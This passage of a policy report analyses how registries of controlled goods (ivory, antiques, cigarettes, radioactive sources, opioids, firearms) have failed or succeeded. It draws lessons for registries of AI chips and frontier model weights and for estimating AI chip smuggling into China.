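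Hsiang and Sekar (2016) replied in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* that giving more weight to sites with more carcasses reduced the jump only from 0.129 to 0.128. They weighted each site by its average number of carcasses over the whole period, whereas the advisers wanted to use each year's count. Hsiang and Sekar objected that poaching produces carcasses, so the advisers' method would give the most weight to the years with the most poaching.

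Hsiang and Sekar also tested several of the other possible causes. Chinese sales of gold, jewellery and diamonds showed no jump in 2008, and neither did the more limited data on poaching of rhinos, tigers and leopards. Their argument that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain the jump, is less convincing because freight rates had already collapsed in the second half of 2008. The sale also happened only once, so an unmeasured event in the same year could have caused the jump.

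The economists Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, found the jump only at sites with few carcasses. Of the 77 sites, 24 averaged fewer than three carcasses, while the seven largest accounted for 51.5% of the poached elephants in the data. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one can double the illegal share from one third to two thirds. They calculated that the jump would lose statistical significance if field workers at small sites had wrongly classed just seven carcasses as illegal in 2008, out of nearly 1,000 worldwide. They suggest that new funding for training may have led staff to identify more illegal deaths.

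According to McKenzie's *Weekly links September 30*, Hsiang and Sekar responded that this re-analysis contained statistical and coding errors, and that the jump also appeared at large sites once they corrected those errors.

Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on classifying carcasses. Do and his co-authors found no marked change in raw ivory prices in Africa or China in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar argue that prices reveal little, because easier smuggling lowers them and higher demand raises them, so the two effects could cancel out. This argument is reasonable for China but weaker for Africa. There, cheaper smuggling and higher demand would both let middlemen pay poachers more, so both should raise the price.

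*The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a 10% increase in the price of ivory leads to only about 4% more poaching. At that rate, the price would have had to rise by about 165% to increase poaching by 66%. The price data would very likely show such a large rise, although they include only 4,873 raw ivory prices from 46 years, and the 4% estimate may not hold for so large a change.

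The two sides have not settled the dispute. Hsiang and Sekar revised their paper in 2019 and kept the main finding. CITES members also remain divided about ivory sales. Before the treaty's meeting in late 2025, *Consensus on ivory trade at the forthcoming CITES CoP20 summit unlikely*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, described proposals to resume commercial trade. There is fairly good evidence that the 2008 sale did not reduce poaching for long, since neither side's analysis shows a lasting fall. The evidence that it increased poaching by two thirds is much weaker.

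Even if that claim is right, it is not evidence that registration causes smuggling. China already had its register in 2004, and the change in 2008 was in how much ivory dealers could lawfully sell. The closest equivalent for chips would be licensing a large batch for a country where smuggled chips of the same model were already in use. If the record did not identify individual chips, the smuggled ones would become easier to pass off as licensed.

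### Comparing two countries' customs records

Studies of smuggling often rely on seizures and prosecutions, which can mislead. NBER's *Measuring Tariff Evasion and Smuggling* makes this point about corruption: no detected cases could mean that there is no corruption or that the enforcers are taking part. In *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling*, Fisman and Wei (2009) found a way to estimate antiques smuggling without relying on detected cases.

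One method of detecting antiques smuggling compares the exporting country's record of a trade with the importing country's. Most countries forbid the export of important antiques without a permit, so smugglers hide them from customs on the way out or declare them as cheap souvenirs. American customs generally does not treat an antique as contraband merely because it left another country illegally. The United States also charges no tariff on antiques, and it can seize goods that an importer declares falsely. Smugglers therefore have a reason to declare an antique accurately when it enters the United States, even if they concealed it on export.

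Suppose country A records $4 million of antiques exported to the United States in a year, while American customs records $10 million arriving from country A. Then 60% of the imports are missing from country A's export records. If country B records $9 million and American customs records $10 million, only 10% is missing. All else equal, country A probably has more smuggling.

Fisman and Wei's main measure is log(1 + imports) − log(1 + exports), which is about 0.92 for country A and 0.11 for country B. Logarithms make the measure depend on the ratio between the two records, so a large country does not score higher just because it trades more. Adding 1 lets the formula work when a country records no exports.

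They calculated this gap for 162 countries from 1996 to 2005 and compared it with survey-based ratings of corruption. The correlation was 0.52 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). It was stronger in countries rich in cultural objects. They identified these countries partly from the highlights of the Metropolitan Museum's collection in New York. According to the blog Illicit Cultural Property (2007), some of the biggest gaps in an early version of the study were in Syria, Iran and Egypt, while Canada and New Zealand had small ones.

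Poor customs records in corrupt countries are unlikely to explain the result for antiques. Fisman and Wei calculated the same gap for toys, which also enter the United States free of tariffs but need no special export permit, and found no correlation with corruption. For antiques arriving in Canada, Germany, Britain and Switzerland, the gap rose with corruption, as it did in the United States, and the relationship was similar.

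A gap between export and import records does not prove smuggling in any particular case. If a statue travels from country A to the United States through a dealer in Switzerland, country A may record an export to Switzerland while American customs records country A as the origin, so the records will disagree even if everyone obeyed the law. Antiques hidden from both customs services create no gap. The gap also doesn't show which objects left illegally or who took them.

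The method also can't easily show whether permits work, because nearly all countries restrict these exports, leaving no good comparison group. Fisman and Wei did examine agreements under which the United States restricts imports of certain objects at another country's request. Their estimates mostly suggested a smaller gap after an agreement, but were generally not statistically significant and were sensitive to small changes in the method. The agreements covered narrow classes of objects, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

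The problem also occurs in rich countries with strong institutions. Acciai, Belloni and colleagues compared Italy's records with those of its trading partners from 1994 to 2023 and found that many cultural goods the partners recorded as coming from Italy were missing from Italy's own export records.

The method suits smuggled chips fairly well, because an American export ban does not by itself make it illegal under Chinese law to import a server and declare it to customs. Analysts of chip smuggling have compared Malaysian and Chinese records of server trade in a similar way. The method does not work for model weights, because customs offices do not record files sent over the internet.

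### Kenya's cigarette stamps

The World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, in force since 2018, requires member countries to ensure that each cigarette pack or its packaging carries a unique mark. The mark is linked to information about where the pack was made and which market it was meant for. The intended market matters because many illicit cigarettes, like many smuggled chips, come from lawful factories.

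Kenya began marking packs long before the protocol. A government audit in 2003 found that manufacturers were hiding some of their production and selling cigarettes tax-free at home after declaring them for export. The government responded with numbered paper stamps, regular inspections and a new tax, which charged a fixed amount for each of four retail price bands instead of a percentage of the factory price. Lawful sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 52% between 2003 and 2004, according to Ross's chapter *Kenya* in a World Bank review. But the lawful market shrank again in 2005 and 2006. Criminals could forge or steal the stamps, and officials had to count them by hand and could not link a stamp to a brand or a production run.

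Kenya improved its paper stamps in 2010 and later replaced them with an electronic system. The Kenya Revenue Authority, which collects the tax, estimates that the illicit share of the market fell from about 15% during the early reforms to 5% after the new system arrived. WHO (2021) credits the system but also stresses stronger enforcement, better cooperation between agencies and higher penalties, so the fall can't be attributed to the system alone.

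The revenue authority's figures are the best available from outside the tobacco industry, but the authority is judging its own programme. Ross found no independent estimate. She distrusts the industry's figures too, because cigarette companies in several countries have exaggerated smuggling to argue against higher taxes.

| Source of the estimate | Interest in the result | Illicit share of Kenya's cigarette market |
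|---|---|---|
| Kenya Revenue Authority, in Ross and WHO | Runs the stamp system | About 15% during the early reforms; 5% after the electronic system |
| Euromonitor's 2016 edition, in Ross | Sells market research | 30.8% in 2003; 26.6% in 2015 |
| Euromonitor's 2017 edition, in Ross | Sells market research | 11.3% in 2003; 9.4% in 2015 |
| BAT Kenya's *Illegal tobacco trade* | Sells lawful cigarettes | Over 25% at the end of 2022 |
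| Kantar, in Muriuki (2025), *Illicit cigarette trade costs Kenya Ksh.9 billion annually, new report reveals* | Market research that BAT Kenya used to call for action | 27% in 2023; 37% in 2024 |
| BAT Kenya, in The Star's *Industry raises alarm as illicit cigarettes now take up 47% of market* (2026) | Sells lawful cigarettes | 47% in 2025 |

Euromonitor, a market research company, cut its estimate for 2015 by almost two thirds from one edition to the next. Both editions show the illicit share falling by about a fifth between 2011 and 2012 and hardly changing afterwards, which would mean the improvement came before the electronic system. But data revised this much are weak evidence about timing too.

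If the recent figures are accurate, most of the gains have disappeared. BAT Kenya, part of British American Tobacco, has an interest in high estimates, but its accounts partly support them. If the number of cigarettes smoked stayed the same while the illicit share rose from 37% to 47%, lawful sales would have fallen by about 16%. The Star reports that BAT Kenya's revenue fell by 10% in 2025. The tax authority could check this better than anyone, because its system counts lawful packs.

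Kenya's system may also have shifted the source of illicit cigarettes abroad. The 2003 audit found extensive cheating by domestic manufacturers, whereas Tobacco Reporter's *Kenya* says that nearly all the illicit cigarettes in the Kantar study came from other countries. Economic theory predicts such displacement, because closer monitoring of Kenyan factories makes smuggling relatively more attractive. But BAT Kenya's list of causes still includes fake stamps and diverted exports, so the shift may be smaller than the Kantar study implies.

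### The European Union's pack codes

The European Union began tracking cigarettes in May 2019. Each pack has a unique code, and companies record its movements from the factory to the last business before the shop. All member countries started on the same day, so researchers can't compare members that had the system with similar members that didn't.

There appears to be no independent EU-wide estimate of the illicit share of cigarettes before and after the tracking codes began in 2019. The most widely quoted figures come from studies by the accounting firm KPMG, commissioned by the cigarette company Philip Morris International. They put the share at roughly 8–9% in the years on either side of the change. This suggests that the codes made little difference, but the figures can't isolate the codes' effect because cigarette taxes also rose in several countries and the pandemic disrupted travel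 soon after the system began.

The codes on tobacco packs can help investigators find where a lawful manufacturer's pack left the supply chain, but illegal factories do not enter their packs in the record. This would be less of a problem for a chip registry, because so few plants can make advanced chips.

### Marks that belong to one item

Criminals could separate both China's ivory cards and Kenya's early stamps from the goods they were supposed to certify. Kenya's newer system makes this harder. Each pack gets a serialised stamp, and equipment on the production line counts the packs and reads a barcode to identify the product, according to the trade publication Reconnaissance. A stamp meant for one brand should therefore be detectable on another.

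Like an ivory card, a serial-number sticker on an AI server can be separated from the item it identifies. In the March 2026 case, a hair dryer was allegedly used to move such labels. An identifier inside the chip would be harder to transfer, but it would need to be unique to each chip, not just each model. If a photograph matches many carvings, or a number matches many H100s, a single permit can cover several items.

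Who runs the system also matters. Cigarette companies promoted their own coding system, Codentify, which had no linked security feature and which critics considered ineffective. The WHO protocol now forbids governments from delegating their duties under it to the tobacco industry. Nvidia's tracking software creates a similar conflict of interest, since the company could lose a customer by reporting that its chips have moved. This gives the government a reason to keep its own copy of the record and test the software independently.

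### Checks where the goods change hands

Marks are useful only if somebody checks them. Kenya's 2010 review of its paper stamps found that officials and traders lacked widely available tools for checking them. The replacement stamps had to pass checks at four points in the supply chain. To enforce the rules, officials also closed three tobacco factories and seven of the country's ten tobacco importers, and recovered at least $50 million in unpaid tax. The closures and recovered tax are more directly connected to enforcement than the change in the illicit share is, but they don't show how much of the enforcement depended on the stamps.

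Checks on chips would be most useful when one company sells a server to another and when a data centre installs it. A record that stopped at the first buyer would be limited in the same way as the EU's tobacco record, which stops before the shop. It could show that a manufacturer sold 1,000 chips to a distributor, but not that the distributor later sold them to a forbidden user.

### Countries that hold the buyers

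The strongest sign that destination countries matter comes from China's ban on its domestic ivory trade, which took full effect on 31 December 2017. *No Trade, No Killing* (Shi, Xu and Zhou, 2024) found that the ban coincided with a 50% fall in elephant poaching and a significant fall in seizures. Because the ban was total, the finding is better evidence about cooperation by the buyers' government than about permits, and other changes at the time may have contributed to the declines.

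EIA (2025) cites research finding that China's most committed buyers kept buying ivory after the ban, both at home and while travelling in places such as Japan, Thailand and Vietnam. China accounted for 56% of the world's seizures of worked ivory between 2021 and 2023, although this could partly reflect active policing.

If the United States ran a chip registry, it couldn't expect the same help from China, which did not agree to the American export controls. Kenya's rules for cigarette exports suggest a partial substitute. Exporters had to deposit the amount of tax they would have owed at home, and an electronic system tracked their cargo. This gave them less to gain from selling the cigarettes inside Kenya.

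A similar deposit could discourage chip diversion. The smuggler in the earlier example made 75 on a shipment if nobody caught him. If the exporter had to collect a deposit of 80 from him, refundable only after the chips passed regular checks at their registered address, the smuggler would lose 5 by diverting them. The deposit would not require help from the government of the country where the chips ended up. But the checks would have to be hard to fool, and honest buyers would have a lot of money tied up in deposits.

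### Stock from before the record

Ivory lasts for decades, and Hsiang and Sekar argue that the ivory sold in 2008 could go on disguising poached ivory long after the sale. Poached ivory can also be stored for years. Their reply quotes a CITES secretariat claim that some recent seizures came from elephants killed in the early 2000s. A dealer with an undocumented tusk can therefore plausibly claim that it is old, and an inspector may have trouble proving otherwise.

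Stolen antiquities can be easier to recover if they were recorded before the theft. The United States bans imports of stolen objects listed in the inventory of a museum or other public institution in a country that has joined the relevant treaty. Looters avoid this rule by digging up objects that nobody has recorded. Many countries claim ownership of anything excavated after a certain date, but to recover an object under American stolen-property law, a country has to prove that the object was dug up on its territory after that date. Fisman and Wei report that the evidence for this is often inadequate in an American court.

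The EU let shops keep selling unmarked cigarette packs made before May 2019 for one more year. A grace period like this works for goods that people use up quickly, but AI chips can run for years. A registry that covered only new chips would leave a large unrecorded stock, and smugglers could claim that their chips were part of it.

Suppose a country has 10,000 H100s when a registry opens, including 500 smuggled ones. If the registry exempts old chips, somebody who smuggles in another 500 can claim that those chips arrived before the registry opened. If all owners have to register by a deadline, chips smuggled in later will be suspect, but the owners of the first 500 may be able to register them and get genuine papers. Officials could catch some of these by comparing serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. For example, a Malaysian owner who registered a chip sold to a company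 in Texas would have to explain how they got it.

Old copies of model weights would be harder to deal with, because there is no factory record of how many exist and a thief can change the date on a file. A deadline would therefore not help officials tell a copy made before the registry opened from one stolen afterwards.

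## Audits, undercover tests and data breaches of existing registers

Statistics on theft and trade seldom show why a register failed. Auditors have learned more by reading registers' files, undercover investigators by lying to the officials who run them, and hackers by breaking into their computers. Most of these findings don't show how many losses a register prevents, but they reveal weaknesses that an AI registry could easily share.

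### Licences for companies that did not exist

Hospitals, factories and builders in the United States need a licence to hold dangerous quantities of radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licences in some states, and 39 others run their own licensing under agreements with it. The fear is that terrorists could buy enough material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. Regulators sort quantities into five categories. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can permanently injure a person, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times.

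The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested this system with fictitious companies. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first test. One company applied to the NRC and received a genuine licence in about four weeks. The investigators altered the licence to raise the amount it allowed, and two suppliers agreed to ship machines that together contained a category 3 quantity. A second company applied to a state regulator, whose examiner said she would visit its office before granting a licence. It had no office, so the investigators withdrew the application.

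The NRC suspended its licensing programme on 1 June 2007, when it learned of the test, and issued stricter guidance eleven days later. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), the new guidance generally required a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before the NRC issued a new licence.

GAO tried again in 2015 with three more fictitious companies, using leased but empty premises. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials who visited two of the sites asked enough questions to refuse a licence. At the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got its licence. The investigators altered this licence too, and obtained commitments from sellers for several category 3 quantities that together made a category 2 quantity. The NRC responded by writing to the states and providing extra training on site visits, and in 2019 it told regulators to visit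 every unknown applicant in person.

In the third test, investigators bypassed the licensing office. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that they sent a forged licence to two American vendors, and both sold and shipped a category 3 quantity. The investigators refused the packages on delivery so that the shippers kept control of them. But a foreign vendor asked the state regulator whether the licence was genuine, although no American rule required it to and it stood to lose a sale. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

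In the first two tests, investigators applied for five licences and obtained two. A site visit or the prospect of one stopped the other three. All four American suppliers in the 2007 and 2022 tests agreed to sell. These numbers are too small to give a failure rate, and GAO was looking for weak points. But site visits might work less well against chip smugglers than they did against GAO, which did not try to make its empty premises look like a business. The defendants in the March 2026 server case allegedly stocked a warehouse with thousands of replicas.

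### A check that sellers could skip

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already runs a registry of radioactive sources that is similar to a chip registry. Its National Source Tracking System holds the manufacturer, serial number and site address of each category 1 and 2 source, and companies must report a sale by the end of the next business day. Anyone selling a category 1 or 2 quantity must verify the customer's licence through a linked system or directly with a regulator, so GAO's investigators did not try to buy one. Sellers of category 3 quantities may accept a copy of the licence instead. The investigators therefore made two purchases below the category 2 threshold, and showed that a terrorist might reach it by combining purchases.

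A chip registry would have the same flaw if it let sellers accept a copy of a buyer's registration certificate. It could avoid this by requiring sellers to look up the buyer in the registry before every sale, large or small.

The NRC has not closed the gap. In 2017 its staff considered tracking category 3 sources and licences centrally, which would have cost regulators and industry about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year, but judged the risk too small to justify it. The NRC later drafted a narrower rule that would have made sellers verify category 3 licences, but the commissioners split 2–2. They announced the deadlock in March 2024, and two years later GAO found that they had done nothing further. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012.

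The NRC and GAO disagree mainly about which harms to count. The NRC counts early deaths and radiation injuries, and a dirty bomb would probably cause few of either. GAO also counts evacuation, cleanup and lost business, and cites estimates by Sandia National Laboratories of $24 billion to $30 billion in damage from one bomb. If the NRC spread the set-up cost over ten years, central tracking would cost about $2.8 million a year. That would be worth paying if it lowered the yearly chance of a $24 billion attack by about one in 8,600. Nobody can measure a change that small, so evidence alone is unlikely to settle the disagreement. A chip registry could face a similar dispute, because the harm from a diverted chip is at least as hard to estimate in dollars.

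### A database that officials barely used

American manufacturers and distributors of controlled drugs report their shipments to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whose ARCOS database stores the reports. The DEA also limits how much of each opioid companies may produce, so it had both a custody record and control over supply while opioid abuse spread. The DEA raised the limit for oxycodone by 400% between 2002 and 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019). Opioid deaths grew by about 8% a year between 1999 and 2013, according to Horowitz's *A Message from the Inspector General* (2019), a rate that would almost triple them over that period.

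The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, led by Michael Horowitz, examined the DEA's work from 2010 to 2017 in *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). The office found that the DEA had been slow to respond to rising diversion and had not used its data systems or its strongest administrative powers effectively.

In August 2017 the DEA's ARCOS database held orders from about 1,100 of roughly 1,400 registered manufacturers and distributors, according to a passage quoted in the Southeast Texas Record. A separate DEA database, for orders that companies themselves considered suspicious, contained reports from only eight companies. Others had apparently sent their reports to the DEA's field offices, which had no way to upload them. The field offices couldn't find the missing reports when the inspector general asked for them.

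Nobody knows how much diversion the DEA would have prevented by studying its own data. In the later years of the epidemic, many people died from illegally made fentanyl, which a record of lawful shipments would not have included. The case still contrasts with the 1989 act on drug precursors, which seems to have disrupted the heroin and cocaine markets for a time. Officials could examine records and stop shipments under both systems, so the legal power to do so is not enough to prevent diversion.

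The Chip Security Act could repeat the DEA's mistake. It would require exporters to tell BIS about diverted chips but doesn't say what BIS must do with the reports. An inexpensive safeguard would be to publish each year how many reports arrived, how many companies sent them and how many led to an investigation. The DEA's suspicious-order system was 11 years old when the inspector general's review came out, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019). If the DEA had published a yearly count of the companies in it, somebody would probably have noticed the problem much sooner.

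### The break-in at the chemical security system

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an online system in which chemical plants described their dangerous chemicals, weak points and plans for guarding against attack. It also held information about people the plants had submitted for security vetting. An intruder attacked the system between 23 and 26 January 2024, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The intruder installed a hidden program on a device made by Ivanti and used it several times over two days.

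Security Affairs reports that CISA found no sign that the intruder got past that device or copied any data. But CISA couldn't rule out that he had seen vulnerability assessments and security plans, and it warned the plants of this. It did not link the break-in to any theft or attack on a plant.

Even a possible leak of this kind is hard to remedy, because new fences, guard routines and storage arrangements take months. CISA (2024) wrote to the plants on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. If an intruder had copied the plans in January, he could have used them all spring before the plants received a warning. McKernon and colleagues propose that AI developers send the government a similar description of the security around their weights.

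### The French shooting federation

The clearest case of thieves using a stolen register comes from France. Between 18 and 20 October 2025, hackers took the personal details of about 250,000 members and 750,000 former members of the French shooting federation. They began with one compromised internal account and extracted the data through an outside contractor's system, according to Génération-NT's *Un jeune hacker de 18 ans arrêté pour le piratage*. The file contained names, home addresses, phone numbers and licence numbers. It did not list anyone's guns, but sport shooters are likely to keep guns at home.

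Paris prosecutors have said that thieves used the data to steal guns, both by breaking in and by posing as police officers. *Piratage à la Fédération française de tir*, a gun shop's repost of an article from the newspaper Libération, cites a police source who linked the case to a theft of two pistols in Limoges, a similar theft in Nice and an attempt in Paris. In early January 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old man whom they suspect of helping to leak the data and resell it on Telegram. The link between the breach and at least a few thefts is well supported because the prosecutors have access to the investigation, although their statement is not a court verdict.

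The total number of thefts is much less certain. *15 armes volées à Miramas* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, spoke of 20 to 30 burglaries that might be connected to the breach. It also describes the theft of 15 guns and about 200 cartridges from a shooter's home in August, and says no public evidence connects that theft to the stolen data.

Burglary totals would not help much in finding the true number. If one French home in 200 is burgled each year, about 625 of the 250,000 current members would be burgled in the six months after the breach even if no data had leaked, and another 20 or 30 could easily pass for normal variation. Police have to rely on evidence from each case, such as a burglar's phone with the file on it or a fake officer who knows the victim's licence number.

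Three quarters of the stolen records belonged to former members, including a writer for Infosecurity Magazine who had let his licence expire in 2016 and had not lived in France for over a decade. If the federation had deleted old records, it would have lost 250,000 addresses instead of a million. The French state keeps its register of guns in a separate system. DEPSA, an office of the interior ministry, told shooters in its *Message aux tireurs sportifs enregistrés dans le Système d'information sur les armes* (2025) that the breach had not touched that register. The thieves therefore got a list of shooters but not of the guns each one owned.

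That protection lasted about five months. In March 2026 somebody misused the account of a company with access to the state register and extracted gun owners' names and addresses and the make and model of their guns, according to a member's written question in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament. The ministry said that its central system had not been directly compromised.

The federation then suffered a second attack between 12 and 15 October 2026. *Cyberattaque contre la FFTir* (2026) says that the intruder used ordinary members' accounts to read other members' data, while the federation's online licence check received a very large number of queries. The intruder obtained about 64,000 identity photographs and almost 19,000 documents. A licence check is meant for looking up one person, but without a limit on queries, anyone can use it repeatedly to copy much of the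 register.

### When a newspaper published the list

*Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022), a study of Memphis, Tennessee, found that exposing a register does not always attract thieves, despite what the French case might suggest. On 12 December 2008 the city's largest newspaper put a searchable database of handgun carry permit holders on its website, showing names, ages and zip codes. Acquisti and Tucker compared burglaries before and after people learned of the database, in zip codes with many permits and in zip codes with few.

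The database had about five page views a day in December 2008, according to 2010 slides by Acquisti and Tucker. On 6 February 2009 there was a deadly shooting outside a Memphis shopping centre. Two days later a reader posted a link to the database, and the National Rifle Association began a campaign against the newspaper. The database had 589,697 page views in February. The delay helps the study because it separates the database's publication from when burglars could plausibly have heard of it.

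Burglaries fell in zip codes with more permits and rose in those with fewer, although gun-rights groups had warned that the list would lead burglars to gun owners' homes. Law Officer, repeating another outlet's account, puts the changes at 1.7 fewer burglaries a week in the zip codes with the most permits and 1.5 more in those with the fewest. If those figures are right, many burglars may have moved to places where they thought residents were less likely to be armed.

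The study covers one city and one event. The recession, which was deepening in early 2009, could explain part of the pattern if it raised burglary more in poorer areas and those areas also had fewer permits. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure always attracts thieves.

The two cases probably differ because the lists gave thieves different information. A carry permit suggests that the owner may be at home with a loaded gun, and the Memphis database gave only a zip code, so a burglar who wanted a gun still had to find the house. The French file gave exact addresses and phone numbers, so a thief could wait until the house was empty or pose as a police officer. A list can therefore both make targets easier for thieves to find and deter them, and which effect is larger depends on what the list contains.

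Publishing which AI developers had passed a demanding security inspection might deter attacks on them, but it would also show hackers which developers hadn't passed, much as the Memphis list may have led burglars to areas with few permits.

### Rules for a list of sites that hold frontier weights

No government has yet kept a detailed list of the sites that hold frontier weights, so rules for one have to be based on analogy with these other registers. The first step is to decide the list's purpose. It can't reveal a stolen copy, so it would protect weights mainly by letting inspectors look up which sites to visit and whom to call in an emergency, and it needs only enough information for that.

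| Information | Where to keep it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of registered developers | Public list | Anyone |
| Which sites hold complete copies of which models, with code numbers instead of addresses | Regulator's custody record | A few named officials |
| The key that matches code numbers to addresses | A separate system with no internet connection | Inspectors, for the sites they are about to visit |
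| Security plans and detailed inspection findings | The developer's premises | Inspectors, on site |
| Names of employees who can reach the weights | The developer's premises | Inspectors, on site; investigators after a suspected theft |
| Entries for copies that the developer has deleted | Offline archive, with a fixed date for destruction | Investigators |

The security plans matter most, because a hacker who had both them and the custody record could pick out the weakest site. If each developer kept its own plans, he would have to break into every developer separately. The regulator's staff would then have to travel to the sites to compare them. The regulator could keep a pass or fail for each site, but even that should stay out of the custody record, since it would show a thief which sites had failed.

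Employees' names deserve almost as much care. The thieves in France who posed as police had a file of real names and licence numbers. A thief seeking model weights could call an engineer, pretend to be from the registry and quote her site's code number. The registry could make this harder by never asking for files or passwords over the phone, and by telling every developer that it never will.

Deleting old entries involves a trade-off. If a stolen model turns up three years after the theft, investigators will want to know who held copies at the time, and a registry that keeps only current entries won't have that information. An offline archive is a reasonable compromise, provided that someone destroys the records on schedule.

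Suppose the registry covers 200 sites and limits each official to opening five entries a day. An intruder with one official's password would need 40 days to copy the list, which gives staff time to notice. With ten passwords, the intruder would need only four days, about as long as the October 2026 attack in France lasted, so the system should count queries across all accounts as well as for each one. The regulator could also add a few fictitious sites, each with its own contact email address. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to write to those addresses, so a message to one would suggest that somebody had copied the list.

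A company that needs to check a registration, such as a cloud provider with a new customer, should get only a yes or no. The NRC's licence check works roughly this way for category 1 and 2 materials, letting a seller confirm a customer's licence without receiving the whole record.

A weights registry could be small enough for people to follow up every anomaly. If each of the 200 sites confirmed its entry once a month, about ten confirmations would arrive per working day, and one or two officials could call about any that were late or strange. They might find a site that had closed without deleting its copy, or a developer running its model at a site that wasn't on the list. A register of several million chips would be more like ARCOS. Software would have to pick out suspicious entries, such as a month-old company ordering thousands of chips, and managers would have to give staff the time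 and authority to investigate them.

The public can't see whether a confidential registry is working. An inspector general who could demand the DEA's files revealed how little the agency used its data, and GAO showed how easily a fictitious company could get a licence. An AI registry would need a similar auditor, with full access to its records and permission to run undercover tests. The auditor could try to register a data centre that doesn't exist, or call the registry while posing as a police officer and ask for an address.

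## Court cases and estimates of AI chip smuggling

Most of what the public knows about AI chip smuggling comes from a few prosecutions and newspaper investigations. Researchers have used these cases to estimate how many chips have reached China. The cases also show which records existed when the chips went missing and how smugglers evaded them.

### How many chips have reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the total smuggled, about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

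Epoch estimates the total in two ways. One starts with allegations of diversion outside China. Public cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch reduces the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling.

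The estimate depends mostly on the share of all smuggling that the known cases are assumed to represent. If those cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total would be about 190,000 at a share of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling is about 25%. It chose this figure partly because researchers put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It also argues that catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments, which should make detection more common than for some other illicit goods. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch gives the upper end of its range as 80% in its main text but 60% in a note.

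The other calculation starts with resale inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch multiplies an estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which it thinks could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import themselves.

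The diversion calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale calculation gives 700,000. Epoch averages the two, which narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated, but several cases appear in both and much of the evidence comes from the same few newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's interval.

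### Lower and higher estimates

An earlier Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated smuggling for 2024 only, with a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000, but it only weakly confirms the CNAS estimate because Epoch based part of its resale calculation on the CNAS model.

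CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise chips they do not yet have, and CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

US officials gave a far lower figure in July 2025, estimating that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). That estimate now looks too low. Epoch equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case with about 80,000 chips. At that ratio, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors explicitly say went to China would contain about 16,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one scheme sent China almost two-thirds as many chips in a few weeks as officials estimated had arrived in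 total.

More recently, The Information, a technology news site, alleged that one network of companies had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The network's total would exceed the 157,000 chips in all of Epoch's public cases, although the two counts overlap because The Information links Megaspeed to the network. If the claim is right, Epoch had good reason to assume that most smuggling was still undetected.

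### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Comparing customs records, as Fisman and Wei did for antiques, also points to large-scale chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

If the missing $3.2 billion were all smuggled servers, with the same prices and mix of chips as the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling through this one route would then equal over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. But some of the servers may have held no restricted chips, and others may have passed through Malaysia without appearing in its export statistics. Malaysia required no permit to re-export AI chips until July 2025, so smugglers had less reason to deceive its customs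 officers for most of the period.

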